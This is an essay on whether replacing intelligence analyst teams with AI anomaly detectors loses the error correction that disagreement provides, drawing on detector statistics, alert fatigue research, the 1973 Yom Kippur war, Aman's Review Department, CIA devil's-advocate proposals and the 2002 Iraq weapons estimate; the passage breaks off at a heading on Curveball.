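# Does replacing analyst teams with AI anomaly detection remove the error correction that comes from disagreement?

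## How disagreement catches errors, and what an anomaly detector does instead

Anomaly detection software learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it by more than a set threshold. Banks run it on card payments, factories on machine sensors, and security teams on network traffic and staff computer activity. In intelligence work, teams of analysts have traditionally done the equivalent job by hand. They read incoming reports, pick out what looks odd, argue about what it means and write an assessment for whoever has to act on it. The analytic pipeline is this sequence from collected data through filtering, interpretation and review to the finished assessment.

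Analysts catch some of their mistakes by disagreeing. They judge separately, pool what each of them knows and challenge each other's explanations. Replacing them with software that finds the anomalies, ranks them and drafts the assessment may remove some of that checking.

The effect on error correction depends mostly on whether the detector replaces the team or works beside it. Replacing the whole team removes the checking that comes from disagreement, because the detector produces one score for each event and no second opinion. If analysts still judge for themselves alongside the detector, that checking can remain intact, and the detector may add to it. Real teams also disagree less usefully than they could, so replacing one loses less error correction than replacing an ideal team would. No known field trial has replaced an intelligence team with an anomaly detector and counted the errors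 that went uncaught, so the evidence has to come from related cases, such as past intelligence failures, experiments on dissent, and hospitals that gave AI part of the work of paired human readers.

### Three ways disagreement corrects error

An old argument for asking several people is that their errors partly cancel. Francis Galton made it in 1907 using a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox, taking the median guess as the crowd's judgment. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) uses his experiment to show how a combined answer can be closer to the truth than one person's. Davis-Stober and colleagues note in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) that the benefit is uncontroversial under Galton's conditions, where individual judgments are largely unbiased and independent. Analysts who share an office, training and sources do not obviously meet either condition.

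A formula shows how much independence matters. Two judges have correlated errors when they tend to go wrong on the same cases. Suppose n analysts are equally good, each makes errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The term (1 − ρ)/n shrinks as the team grows, but the separate ρ term does not. For example, if five analysts estimate the probability of an attack and each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, then n = 5 and σ = 10.

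| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Typical error of the average | Number of independent judges worth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

At ρ = 1, the five do no better than one of them alone. The last column uses the formula n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] from *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a mathematical model of committees and review panels. By the same formula, twelve evaluators whose leanings correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators. Averaging still reduces the random variation in their scores to 0.29 of one member's, so the panel becomes steadier and more confident while staying almost as biased as any single member. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already reached the general result that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, in *Limits for the Precision and Value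 of Information from Dependent Sources*.

The formula covers only the scatter of errors around their mean. If all five analysts put the risk 15 points too low because they learned the same doctrine, their average is also 15 points too low, and hiring fifty more from the same course won't correct it. Discussion can make matters worse. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on human groups in which social influence made estimates converge without making them more accurate. A team that wants its errors to cancel should therefore collect each analyst's judgment before they discuss the question.

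Meetings have a different use, which is to combine what different people know. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives a small example. Three people must choose between A and B. There are eleven equally convincing facts, seven for A and four for B. All three people know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each person also knows two facts for A that the others don't. Each therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B. A vote would be unanimous for B, and any average of their judgments would also favor B. They can discover that A leads by seven to four only by telling each other what they know.

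Groups often fail to do this. Stasser and Titus argued that discussion favours facts that everyone already has, since more people can bring them up, and facts that support members' existing preferences. In their simulated election, groups of students chose the candidate who had the most support before the discussion over the one whom their combined information favoured. Stasser and Titus also suggested that initial disagreement might bring out more of the scattered facts. In the three-person example, nobody has a reason to go back through the evidence because everyone agrees at first.

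Disagreement about explanations also helps by leading analysts to look for evidence that one explanation predicts and the other does not. Suppose an employee copies four thousand files one night. One analyst thinks it is theft, and another thinks the employee is backing up a laptop that is due for replacement. Because they disagree, both have a reason to look for a replacement order, which neither would have thought relevant alone. Averaging "theft" and "backup" would be useless here. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a handbook published by the CIA, bases much of its advice on this process. Its chapter *Keeping an Open Mind* advises analysts to find the "linchpin assumptions" that drive a conclusion and try to disprove them. It recommends comparing rival hypotheses partly because the comparison shows which assumptions those are.

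### How an anomaly detector works

Real threats are rare, and the known examples seldom resemble the next one. Most detectors therefore learn a model of what is normal and treat distance from it as the sign of an anomaly, as Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues explain in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020).

The baseline is the record of normal activity against which the detector measures new events. The software may use it to estimate p(x), the probability of an event x when nothing is wrong. Each new event gets a score that rises as this probability falls, for example −log p(x). An operator chooses a threshold, and every event that scores above it becomes an alert.

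*Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) describes a ship-tracking system that compresses a stretch of a vessel's track and then tries to rebuild it. The system rebuilds tracks well when they resemble its training data and badly when they are strange, so it uses the squared difference between the real track and the rebuilt one as the score. The threshold is the mean training score plus five standard deviations. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026), the usual threshold is the 95th percentile of training scores, which would produce about 50,000 alerts per million ordinary events. The five-deviation rule would produce fewer than one if scores followed a bell curve exactly, which real scores seldom do.

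So the threshold alone can change the number of false alarms by orders of magnitude, and the data don't determine where to set it. Lowering it catches more threats but also raises more false alarms, so someone has to decide whether a missed threat or a false alarm is worse. A team of analysts can argue about that in each case, whereas an operator who sets a threshold decides it once for thousands or millions of events.

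Detectors that use language models follow the same steps. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of software that reads computer logs, describes a common design in which the system divides the log into stretches, encodes each stretch and computes a score or label. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) audits a design in which a language model reads each employee's working day as a text, and the day's score is how badly the model predicts that text.

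### Ten threats in a million events

Suppose a detector examines one million events, of which ten are real threats. It catches 90% of the threats and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless events. That produces 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so a given alert has roughly a 0.9% chance of being real. The remaining threat is a missed case, or false negative, which means a real threat or fault that nobody flagged.

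Catching more real problems hardly raises the share of alerts that are real. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% adds one real alert to the thousand false ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01%, with the catch rate unchanged, raises the share to about 8%. Axelsson (2000) analyzed a similar case in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, assuming a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions that leave ten records each. Even with perfect detection, only about 2% of alarms were genuine at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. The rate had to fall to about one in 100,000 for two-thirds to be genuine. Axelsson expected that, at the higher rate, the officer on duty would have learned to ignore the alarm.

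Actual figures can be worse. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied four years of alerts at the security centre of an American supercomputing facility, where nine people faced between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. About one alert in ten thousand was linked to a successful attack. Nearly half were "benign triggers", meaning the alert was correct but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity. The alerts came from written rules, so the figures don't measure a learned detector, but they do show how other alerts can fill a queue when successful attacks are rare.

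People become worse at spotting threats as threats become rarer, according to research reviewed in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023). In one of those experiments, participants who had trained on alarms that were real 52% of the time later caught more threats, with fewer false alarms, than those who had trained on alarms that were real 12% of the time. For an analyst reviewing the detector's alerts in the example, fewer than one in a hundred is real. Keeping a human reviewer therefore does not guarantee that the reviewer will remain a good check on the detector.

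### What the detector leaves undone, and what it does better

An alert only marks an event as unusual. Angdembay points out that a day can score high because it is unusual for that employee, because the employee differs from the people in the baseline, or because the record contains fields that are hard to predict. The score does not separate these causes. In tests on simulated workplace logs, the detector's full score distinguished an insider's days of misuse from the same person's ordinary days with an accuracy of 0.684, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting only the text that described behaviour, and leaving out the text about the calendar, the organisation and the employee's personality, raised the figure to 0.851. Part of the original score had reflected who the employee was. Angdembay cites guidance on insider threats that separates detecting an anomaly from the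 inquiry that substantiates or refutes it. Rival explanations matter during that inquiry, which a detector does not conduct.

Events below the threshold are a harder problem because nobody reviews them. In the worked example, the detector leaves 998,991 events unflagged, and one of them is a threat. Even if the detector had caught nothing, 99.999% of the unflagged events would be harmless, so a long quiet period is very weak evidence that it works. Finding missed threats requires someone to look without the detector's help. If two reviewers do this, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many threats both missed. At the supercomputing centre, forensic reports from outside the alert system provided this check, and Yang and colleagues found that network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period they studied.

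Some threats stay below the threshold, and more computing power does not fix this. Ruff and colleagues describe group anomalies, in which each event looks normal but the series is strange. They also warn about contaminated baselines, in which a fault or a spy already active during training becomes part of the software's model of normality. Axelsson adds that an attacker may deliberately train the system to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary.

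People also widen the area a detector ignores, usually for good reasons. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) followed nine years of changes to a public collection of written detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, maintainers add an exclusion that tells the rule to ignore the circumstance causing them. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. An intruder without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions that depended on a file's location or name just by choosing a filename. Maintainers add exclusions as part of dealing with false alarms, but no one is responsible for removing them later. Written rules are simpler than learned baselines, but false alarms put the same pressure on anyone who tunes a detector.

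A detector still has advantages over a team. It can check every record, and even the modest installation in Axelsson's example produced a million a day, far more than any team could read or discuss. It is also consistent. People give different answers to the same case on different days, while fixed software always gives the same input the same score, though it also repeats any bias it has on every event. Finally, a senior officer's displeasure doesn't lower a score, though it may sway some junior analysts. Rank can still influence the outcome through the people who choose the data, set the threshold and decide whether to act on an alert.

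### Replacing the team, filtering its input, adding a judge

How much these strengths and gaps matter depends on how the organisation uses the detector. It can replace the team, sending the detector's output straight to the decision-maker with no independent human judgment. It can use the detector as a filter, so that analysts judge only the cases the software passes on. Or it can add the detector's output to the analysts' own judgments, while analysts still examine cases the software has not selected.

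Suppose the detector catches 90% of real threats, the team recognises 80% of those it examines, and their misses are independent. If the detector replaces the team, 90% of threats produce an alert, but nobody works out what the alerts mean. If the team filters the detector's alerts, a threat reaches the decision-maker only when both catch it, and 72% do. If either can raise a case, 98% of threats get through, but so do more false alarms. When their errors overlap as much as possible, the team misses every threat the detector misses. The filter then passes 80% of threats, and letting either raise a case passes 90%, which is no better than the detector alone. An extra judge therefore helps only to the extent that it errs on different cases, and different AI models, like analysts trained on the same course, make correlated errors.

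The 98% also depends on the team being able to examine every event, which it cannot do with a million of them. In practice, people can examine a sample of the unflagged material, or cases that reach them from other sources. When two judges do see the same case, a disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person and a machine judge each case independently. If they agree, the case is closed, and if they disagree, a majority vote decides it. Settling disagreements is called arbitration, and it directs limited attention to the cases known to contain an error. A second judge can also expose errors that would never appear in one judge's records. Arbuzov recounts that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees, in 2014 and again in 2021, and about half of the papers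 that one committee accepted were absent from the other's list.

Most security software acts as a filter, often in more than one layer. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the detectors that generate alerts from the tools that rank and discard them before an analyst looks. It also reports that analysts who face a steady stream of poor alerts add their own filters, such as blanket suppression rules and reading only what a tool marks as severe. Even if the analysts keep their jobs, a filter replaces them for every event below its threshold. In the worked example, the team can still disagree about 1,009 events, but the other 998,991 are screened only by the detector.

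## The 1973 war and the offices created to argue the other side

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The Israeli army had relied on its intelligence directorate, Aman, to warn of an attack early enough to call up the reserves. Aman had collected plenty of evidence of the preparations and shown it to the country's leaders, but had told them that war was unlikely. Israel won after 19 days of fighting, in which more than 2,600 of its soldiers died.

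Aman had already detected the anomalies, so better detection would not have helped much. The failure came later, when analysts had to decide what the anomalies meant.

### The concept and the evidence against it

Aman's estimate rested on a line of reasoning that Israelis later called "the concept":

1. Egypt wanted a large war to win back much of the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967.
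2. Egypt believed it could not fight such a war until it could offset the Israeli Air Force and strike deep inside Israel. For that it needed advanced strike aircraft or surface-to-surface missiles from the Soviet bloc.
3. Egypt did not yet have these weapons, so it would not attack.
4. Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

The conclusion followed from the premises, good sources supported them, and the concept had apparently proved right several times before. But the first premise went out of date in 1972, when Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided on a limited war. His army would take a small part of Sinai under the cover of improved air defences, and he would use the crisis to start negotiations over the rest. This plan did not require new aircraft, so Aman was waiting for weapons that Egypt no longer needed. The mistake also affected Aman's estimate of Syria, because the fourth premise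 made it depend on the Egyptian one.

Aman's analysts fitted the new evidence to the concept as it arrived.

| Evidence | Aman's reading |
|---|---|
| Syrian forces massing near the border | Syria feared an Israeli attack |
| Egyptian forces deploying along the border | Egypt was holding an exercise |
| Soviet advisers' families leaving Syria | No clear explanation, but the estimate stayed the same |
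| Listening devices in Egypt picking up nothing unusual | The estimate was right |

There were other signs. King Hussein of Jordan had warned Prime Minister Golda Meir in person some weeks earlier, and Egypt had allowed its soldiers to break the Ramadan fast. Aman learned of the Soviet families' departure on the night of 4 October. Its director, Eli Ze'ira, was troubled because he couldn't explain the departure, but he kept the estimate.

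Explaining signs away one at a time is a mistake even when each explanation is plausible. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of war at 2% and then sees four signs, each twice as likely if war is coming as if it isn't. One sign raises the chance to about 4%, which is easy to dismiss. All four raise it to about 25% if the signs are independent. An analyst who dismisses each sign and returns to 2% before considering the next never gets past 4%.

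The listening devices did particular harm because Israel's leaders thought they would reveal an attack, so the lack of unusual traffic reassured them. Ze'ira later testified that the devices were his insurance in case the analysts were wrong. But they ran for only a few hours in the days before the war. By most accounts he refused to switch them on earlier for fear of losing them, though he denied this.

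Israel began to mobilise only after Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian spying for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, gave a specific warning the night before the attack. Even then, Aman's leaders were not certain that war was coming.

American agencies made the same mistake. On 4 October, a joint report judged a major war unlikely. On the day of the attack, an intelligence bulletin described war as "suicidal" for Syria's president and senseless for Egypt. The Israeli and American services shared a view of what would be rational for Sadat, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

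Several Israeli officers did disagree, but Israel's leaders heard none of their views. Hagai Mann, the intelligence officer of the army's Northern Command, thought the Syrians were preparing to attack. Rami Luntz, who headed naval intelligence, saw changes in the Egyptian navy that looked like preparation for war. Some officers in Southern Command expected an Egyptian attack, but their own intelligence chief believed in the concept and disregarded them.

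These officers worked mainly on tactical detail, and the naval and regional staffs did not see all of Aman's most secret sources. This may have helped them, since they could not rely on the reports that reassured Aman's research department. They knew less, but their errors were probably more independent of the department's. Their record looks better in hindsight, though, because few people would remember who had predicted a war if none had happened.

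### Breaking up Aman's monopoly

The government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. The commission recommended removing Ze'ira and two of his senior analysts, but it also blamed the structure they worked in. Aman dominated national assessment, so nobody else could correct it.

*Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) lists four structural changes that the commission wanted. The prime minister would get an intelligence adviser from outside the military. The foreign ministry would strengthen its research unit and take charge of political analysis. Mossad would set up its own analysis unit, and Aman would concentrate on military questions. The commission also called for stronger analysis in the army's regional commands and a way to encourage critical thinking inside Aman.

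Agencies that read the same reports and hold the same view of the enemy would still make correlated errors, but the plan would at least have given the dissenters of 1973 somewhere to take their case.

Israel carried out only part of it. A commission in 1963 had already proposed a stronger foreign ministry unit and an intelligence adviser, with little result. After 1973, other agencies gained some capacity for analysis, but Aman kept the leading role. Roll attributes this to organisational inertia, Aman's opposition and politicians' lack of interest. Zvi Zamir, who headed Mossad during the war, also blamed political rivalry. He said senior ministers did not want the changes to give Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin more power over intelligence.

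The memory of 1973 also had drawbacks. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to begin making peace, Aman still thought the visit might be part of a deception. Amos Yadlin, a later Aman director, said in 2013 that the trauma had left analysts hesitant and too focused on warning of war.

### The Review Department

Aman's own remedy was an office to argue against its assessments. *The Devil's Advocate* (Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, 2023), a history in Hebrew, traces the office's development over nearly fifty years. It began in 1974 as a review function within the research department. The documents listed in the book include a 1975 summary of the first year and a March 1984 order that set up a separate Review Department. Since the mid-1980s, the department's head has reported directly to the director of Aman rather than to the head of research, whose work the department criticises.

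The department comments on assessments, usually when they are nearly finished, and writes papers of its own. Its most formal product is the *ipcha mistabra* paper, named after a phrase from Jewish tradition for the opposite view. The paper sets out evidence and arguments for a thesis that contradicts Aman's, whether or not the department's head believes it. If Aman's leaders find the opposite thesis reasonable, they should re-examine their own. Such papers are rare, which gives them more weight. The department can also address people beyond Aman's leadership, and it has written to naval intelligence and had papers reach the prime minister's office.

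The best-known case concerns southern Lebanon, where the armed group Hezbollah was attacking Israeli troops who had been there for years. Aman expected a unilateral withdrawal to bring more attacks into Israel itself. In March 1998 the department argued the reverse in an *ipcha mistabra* paper. It reasoned that Hezbollah and its Syrian backers would have achieved what they wanted, and that large attacks across the border might bring the Israeli army back. Aman's leaders discussed the thesis several times and rejected it, according to the book's chapter on past cases, written by three former reviewers, Even, Kashi and Israel. A second paper in 1999 and more in 2000 did not change the leaders' minds.

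The office of Ehud Barak, who became prime minister in 1999, was more receptive to the papers. Barak was already determined to leave Lebanon, so the papers probably supported his decision more than they caused it. Israel withdrew in May 2000, and attacks along the border fell. Hezbollah concentrated most of its remaining operations on one disputed area until the 2006 war. Aman never adopted the view that turned out to be right, but Yossi Baidatz, a former head of its research division, called the episode the department's greatest success.

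The same dispute shows how assigned and authentic dissent can differ. In early 2000, the research division wrote its own *ipcha mistabra* paper, arguing that Hezbollah would not carry out attacks after a withdrawal. The director of Aman asked its author, Captain Liat Levy, what she really thought. She said she expected a few attacks rather than peace and quiet. Her own view was less extreme than the paper's and closer to what happened.

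A warning about missiles had even less effect. In April 2003, naval intelligence officers taking a course taught by Shlomo Kashi, then head of the department, asked him whether Hezbollah had anti-ship weapons. The accepted answer was no. Kashi asked the class whether Iran made shore-to-ship missiles, whether it would refuse to supply them to Hezbollah, and whether Hezbollah would turn them down. The answers suggested that Hezbollah probably had such missiles, and that Israel had failed either to collect the evidence or to understand it.

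Kashi then searched the databases and found several reports of such missiles, some of which pointed to a model called the C-802. He wrote to naval intelligence and got no reply. In July 2006, a missile hit the Israeli warship *Hanit* and killed four of its crew. Kashi learned only afterwards that naval intelligence had drafted a reply in 2003 but never sent it. In the draft, naval intelligence acknowledged the reports but argued that Iran would not give such a sophisticated weapon to a terrorist organisation. As in 1973, the reports were already on file but were discounted because of an assumption about the enemy's behaviour. Kashi found them because he had a rival hypothesis and knew what to look for.

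The department has also been wrong. In July 2011 it predicted that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would survive the uprising by leading reforms. Assad kept power for years, but through civil war. Even and colleagues hold up the discovery of a secret Syrian nuclear reactor as a model of critical thinking, but the department played only a small part in it. The credit went to analysts in the nuclear research branch, who kept pressing an unpopular theory that they believed.

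None of this establishes a success rate, and Even and colleagues reject judging the department by one. They argue that if a small office consistently made better assessments than the research division, Aman should replace the division with the office. They would instead judge the department by whether it changes how analysts and commanders think, and they say a few correct warnings would justify its small cost. This is reasonable, but influence on thinking is much harder to check than a forecast. The evidence also comes mostly from insiders. Sternberg is a former head of the department, and the chapter describes its accounts as one side of the story.

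Even the department's supporters are modest about its influence. Kashi wrote that it was much weaker at persuading than at analysing. *Intelligence Supervision* (INSS, 2024), Kobi Michael's review of the book, reports the book's finding that the department works best when the director of Aman trusts its head. The review also describes failed attempts to set up similar review in Mossad and the domestic security service, Shin Bet. The department's warnings in September 2023, weeks before Hamas attacked Israel, did not change the prevailing assessment.

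The department depends on the organisation it criticises, which makes its job harder. A former deputy foreign minister argued in The Jerusalem Post that its officers' promotion may depend on the people whose judgments they attack. Its small staff also has to work mainly from processed reports and summaries, so the evidence it sees has been filtered in the same way as everyone else's.

Treger, who wrote the book's chapter on big data and AI, cites a 2010 measurement of how much those filters removed at one collection organisation. It processed fewer than 1% of the items in its databases and passed on fewer than 1% of those, so fewer than one item in 10,000 reached the analysts. A reviewer who sees only a finished assessment cannot know what the rest contained. Treger therefore wants reviewers to examine earlier stages, including the choice of data and the way engineers turn an intelligence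 question into patterns that software can search for. Treger also suggests that reviewers run anomaly searches themselves and use the results as new material for rival explanations.

### The American attempt

American officials were trying to create something similar at about the same time. William Colby had been director of central intelligence, in charge of the CIA and the wider intelligence community, for about a month when the war began. On 27 October 1973 he wrote to Henry Kissinger that the agencies had failed to give a clear warning. He agreed with Kissinger that they had the facts but misread them, and he wanted to build "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus" into analysis.

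The idea was popular at first. A staff memo said that everyone wanted a challenge mechanism and would disagree only about the details. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, one of Colby's deputies, tried it out by having a staff member act as devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts from across the agencies. He then asked how to make the role permanent. He suggested, among other things, attaching a clearly labelled "artificial" dissent to estimates that the agencies had approved unanimously year after year. His staff experimented with a devil's advocate two other times that year.

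The Product Review Division, a small staff that evaluated the agencies' work, spent most of 1974 on a proposal. Its members mainly interviewed current and former managers, because no mechanism could work without their cooperation. Most of the managers opposed a permanent institution.

Many said that dissent did the most good early, among the analysts drafting a paper. That is sensible, since people are easier to persuade before they have committed themselves. But analysts who share an assumption may have no disagreement to raise. Colby had also warned in his instructions that managers could bury contrary views, yet the managers were now proposing to handle dissent through the normal chain of review.

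Others objected that the National Security Council often wanted papers at very short notice, and that some subjects didn't suit a devil's advocate. Supporters could answer that the procedure should be reserved for papers in which an error would do serious harm, and several opponents accepted using it for those.

The objection about artificiality was harder to answer. Managers said that a devil's advocate drifts toward extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is an act. Later experiments tested a similar worry. Richard Shryock, who headed the Product Review Division, thought the answer was to choose someone who did not share the analysts' preconceptions, feel bound by their consensus, or read all the current reporting. Such a person might know less about the subject but would see it differently, and might not have to pretend to disagree.

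Managers also feared confusing policymakers. One asked what a president's advisers were supposed to do with an opposing case that the agencies did not believe. Shryock replied that the opposing case was mainly for the analysts, to remind them of what they might have overlooked, and that policymakers did not need to see it.

George Carver, who oversaw the officers responsible for national estimates, made the sharpest criticism in a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but it is rash to assume they always are. In his view, an institution for opposing them showed too little confidence in the analysts. But testing a judgment does not require assuming it is false, and Carver himself agreed that nearly unanimous papers needed particular care.

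The proposal, finished in November 1974, offered many options, from an occasional challenger or a panel of three or four eminent outsiders to a new office as large as Carver's whole organisation. The division observed that the options managers accepted most readily were generally those least likely to have a real impact. This was partly because the division had asked the people whose work the challenger would disrupt.

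In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise. Carver's officers would make sure that papers represented minority views. Carver or his successor would appoint a senior devil's advocate only when a paper was unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious damage if wrong. The advocate would follow the paper from start to finish and look for other dissenters. Nobody has found a record that Colby acted on the plan or that the agencies' joint board discussed it further. The managers' resistance was one reason the plan was dropped, although nearly all of them supported its aim.

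Later groups adopted parts of the idea. A panel of three senior outsiders began reviewing major papers in 1977, and the CIA created its Red Cell, a small unit for unconventional analysis, within days of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

In the Team A/Team B exercise of 1976, a rival team made its own assessment of the same question instead of criticising a draft. The president's foreign intelligence advisers had asked for the exercise because they thought the agencies underestimated the Soviet Union, and they helped to choose the outside experts. The teams that examined Soviet air defences and missile accuracy worked constructively with the government's analysts. The team on Soviet objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes, produced a long attack on the analysts themselves, which someone promptly leaked to support the campaign against détente. The teams may have differed partly because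 evidence can settle a dispute about a missile's accuracy more easily than one about a government's intentions. The choice of people mattered too. A presidential commission later criticised the exercise because its contrarians had argued only for a harder line, so nobody had the job of asking whether the official estimate was already too alarming.

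## The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons: dissent recorded and set aside

In October 2002, about five months before the United States invaded Iraq, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative type of joint assessment. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks soon after the 1991 Gulf War and had not tried to rebuild the nuclear programme.

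The American dissenters of 2002 wrote their objections into the estimate itself, whereas the Israeli officers who expected war in 1973 could not get their views to their country's leaders. The American dissenters were largely right on the nuclear question, but the majority kept its conclusion despite their objections.

President George W. Bush appointed a commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, to explain the failure. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, published in 2005, traces the main judgments to the evidence behind them.

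### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy. CIA analysts thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for a bomb. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) agreed. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought Iraq wanted the tubes as bodies for the Nasser 81, an artillery rocket.

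| Feature | Case for centrifuges | Case for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | It suggested a nuclear use | Iraq had declared the same alloy in its rockets in 1996, and rocket makers in 14 other countries had used it |
| Size | It resembled two old centrifuge designs | It matched the Nasser 81 exactly, while the tubes were too narrow and thick-walled for a good centrifuge |
| Manufacturing tolerances | They were tighter than rockets seemed to need | They were looser than centrifuges usually need, and inexperienced engineers often over-specify when copying a design |
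| Price | Iraq paid a "high" price of up to $17.50 each | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27, even without the tight tolerances |

The order was also strangely large. Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested the tubes for the CIA and found that they could enrich uranium, but not well. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges built from them to make one bomb a year, but it was ordering enough tubes for at least 100,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever run that many centrifuges.

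All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many CIA and DIA analysts came to treat this agreement as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. But evidence supports an explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under its rivals. The tubes had a rocket's exact dimensions, which would be expected if they were meant for rockets but would have to be a coincidence or a disguise if they were meant for centrifuges. The CIA decided it was a disguise and called Iraq's talk of rockets a "cover story", so evidence for rockets could now also count as evidence for centrifuges.

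The CIA took confidence from an apparent second expert opinion. The National Ground Intelligence Center, the army's specialists in conventional weapons, thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, even though the Energy Department had published them in a detailed assessment in August 2001.

The rocket explanation was easy to test. The Nasser 81 was probably a copy of an Italian rocket, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. In early September 2002 the CIA rejected the idea because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The disagreement had led someone to work out which evidence would help to settle it, but the CIA felt too sure of its answer to look for that evidence.

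The CIA paid contractors to spin the tubes at high speed. Their first results, in January 2003, suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA questioned the method, the contractors sent corrected data, and the CIA concluded that the tubes were strong enough. The Energy Department was not persuaded. A spin test could show only what the tubes could do, so it could not settle the dispute over what Iraq wanted them for.

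After the war, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. It did find some inconsistencies, such as Iraq accepting lower-quality tubes for its rockets while still trying to buy better ones abroad. The group attributed this mainly to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

### Five agencies with two incompatible arguments

The agencies' positions in the estimate were as follows.

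| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Yes | Yes, but they would not have concluded this without the tubes |
| National Security Agency and the satellite imagery agency | Yes | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes, because of other evidence |
| State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) | No | The evidence was inadequate |

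Five of these six agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding its programme, but not all for the same reasons. The Energy Department rejected the evidence that the CIA and DIA considered essential. It relied instead on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, its efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together, and reports, based on forged documents, that the country was seeking uranium from Niger.

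The Energy Department was right that the tubes were probably for rockets, and the CIA and DIA were right that the remaining evidence was too weak. Combining those judgments would have left no good case that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. Counting how many agencies agreed with the conclusion hid this. The WMD Commission criticised the phrase "most agencies believe" for the same reason. It also thought the process gave too little weight to the Energy Department's expertise, because every agency had an equal say.

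The Energy Department's position may not have been purely technical. Its analyst told the commission that nobody had applied political pressure, but admitted that, just before a war, the department had not wanted to deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

INR wrote the fullest dissent. The declassified *Key Judgments* (2002) include its view that Iraq's known activities did not "add up to a compelling case". INR accepted the Energy Department's technical assessment of the tubes and gave further reasons for doubt, including the huge quantity, the way Iraq tested them and how little it did to hide the purchases. In an annex, INR called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious". The two dissents were not fully independent either, because INR relied partly on the Energy Department's assessment, but its further reasons made its dissent more than a repetition.

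Policymakers could have learned about the dispute. The one-page summary for the president mentioned INR's view, and the CIA told senior officials that the agencies disagreed about the tubes. But the estimate gave the majority view more prominence. In the key judgments, the Energy Department's objection was one sentence in parentheses, and INR's came at the end. A warning that the agencies knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the Gulf War appeared only on page 13.

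The public learned even less about the dissent. The agencies had begun an unclassified paper in May 2002 at the White House's request. The National Intelligence Council, which oversees the estimates, later tried to make it match the classified estimate, but some expressions of doubt disappeared in the process. The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), began "Iraq has continued". Administration officials then played down the dissents about the tubes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

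The agencies had also worked unusually fast, because a senator had asked for the estimate within three weeks and an estimate normally takes several months. They agreed on the text in one long meeting, and their joint committee of nuclear experts never met to discuss the tubes in the weeks before that meeting. Those involved told the commission that more time would probably not have changed the main judgments. More time might at least have exposed the conflict between the CIA's argument and the Energy Department's.

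### Curveball and the appearance of confirmation

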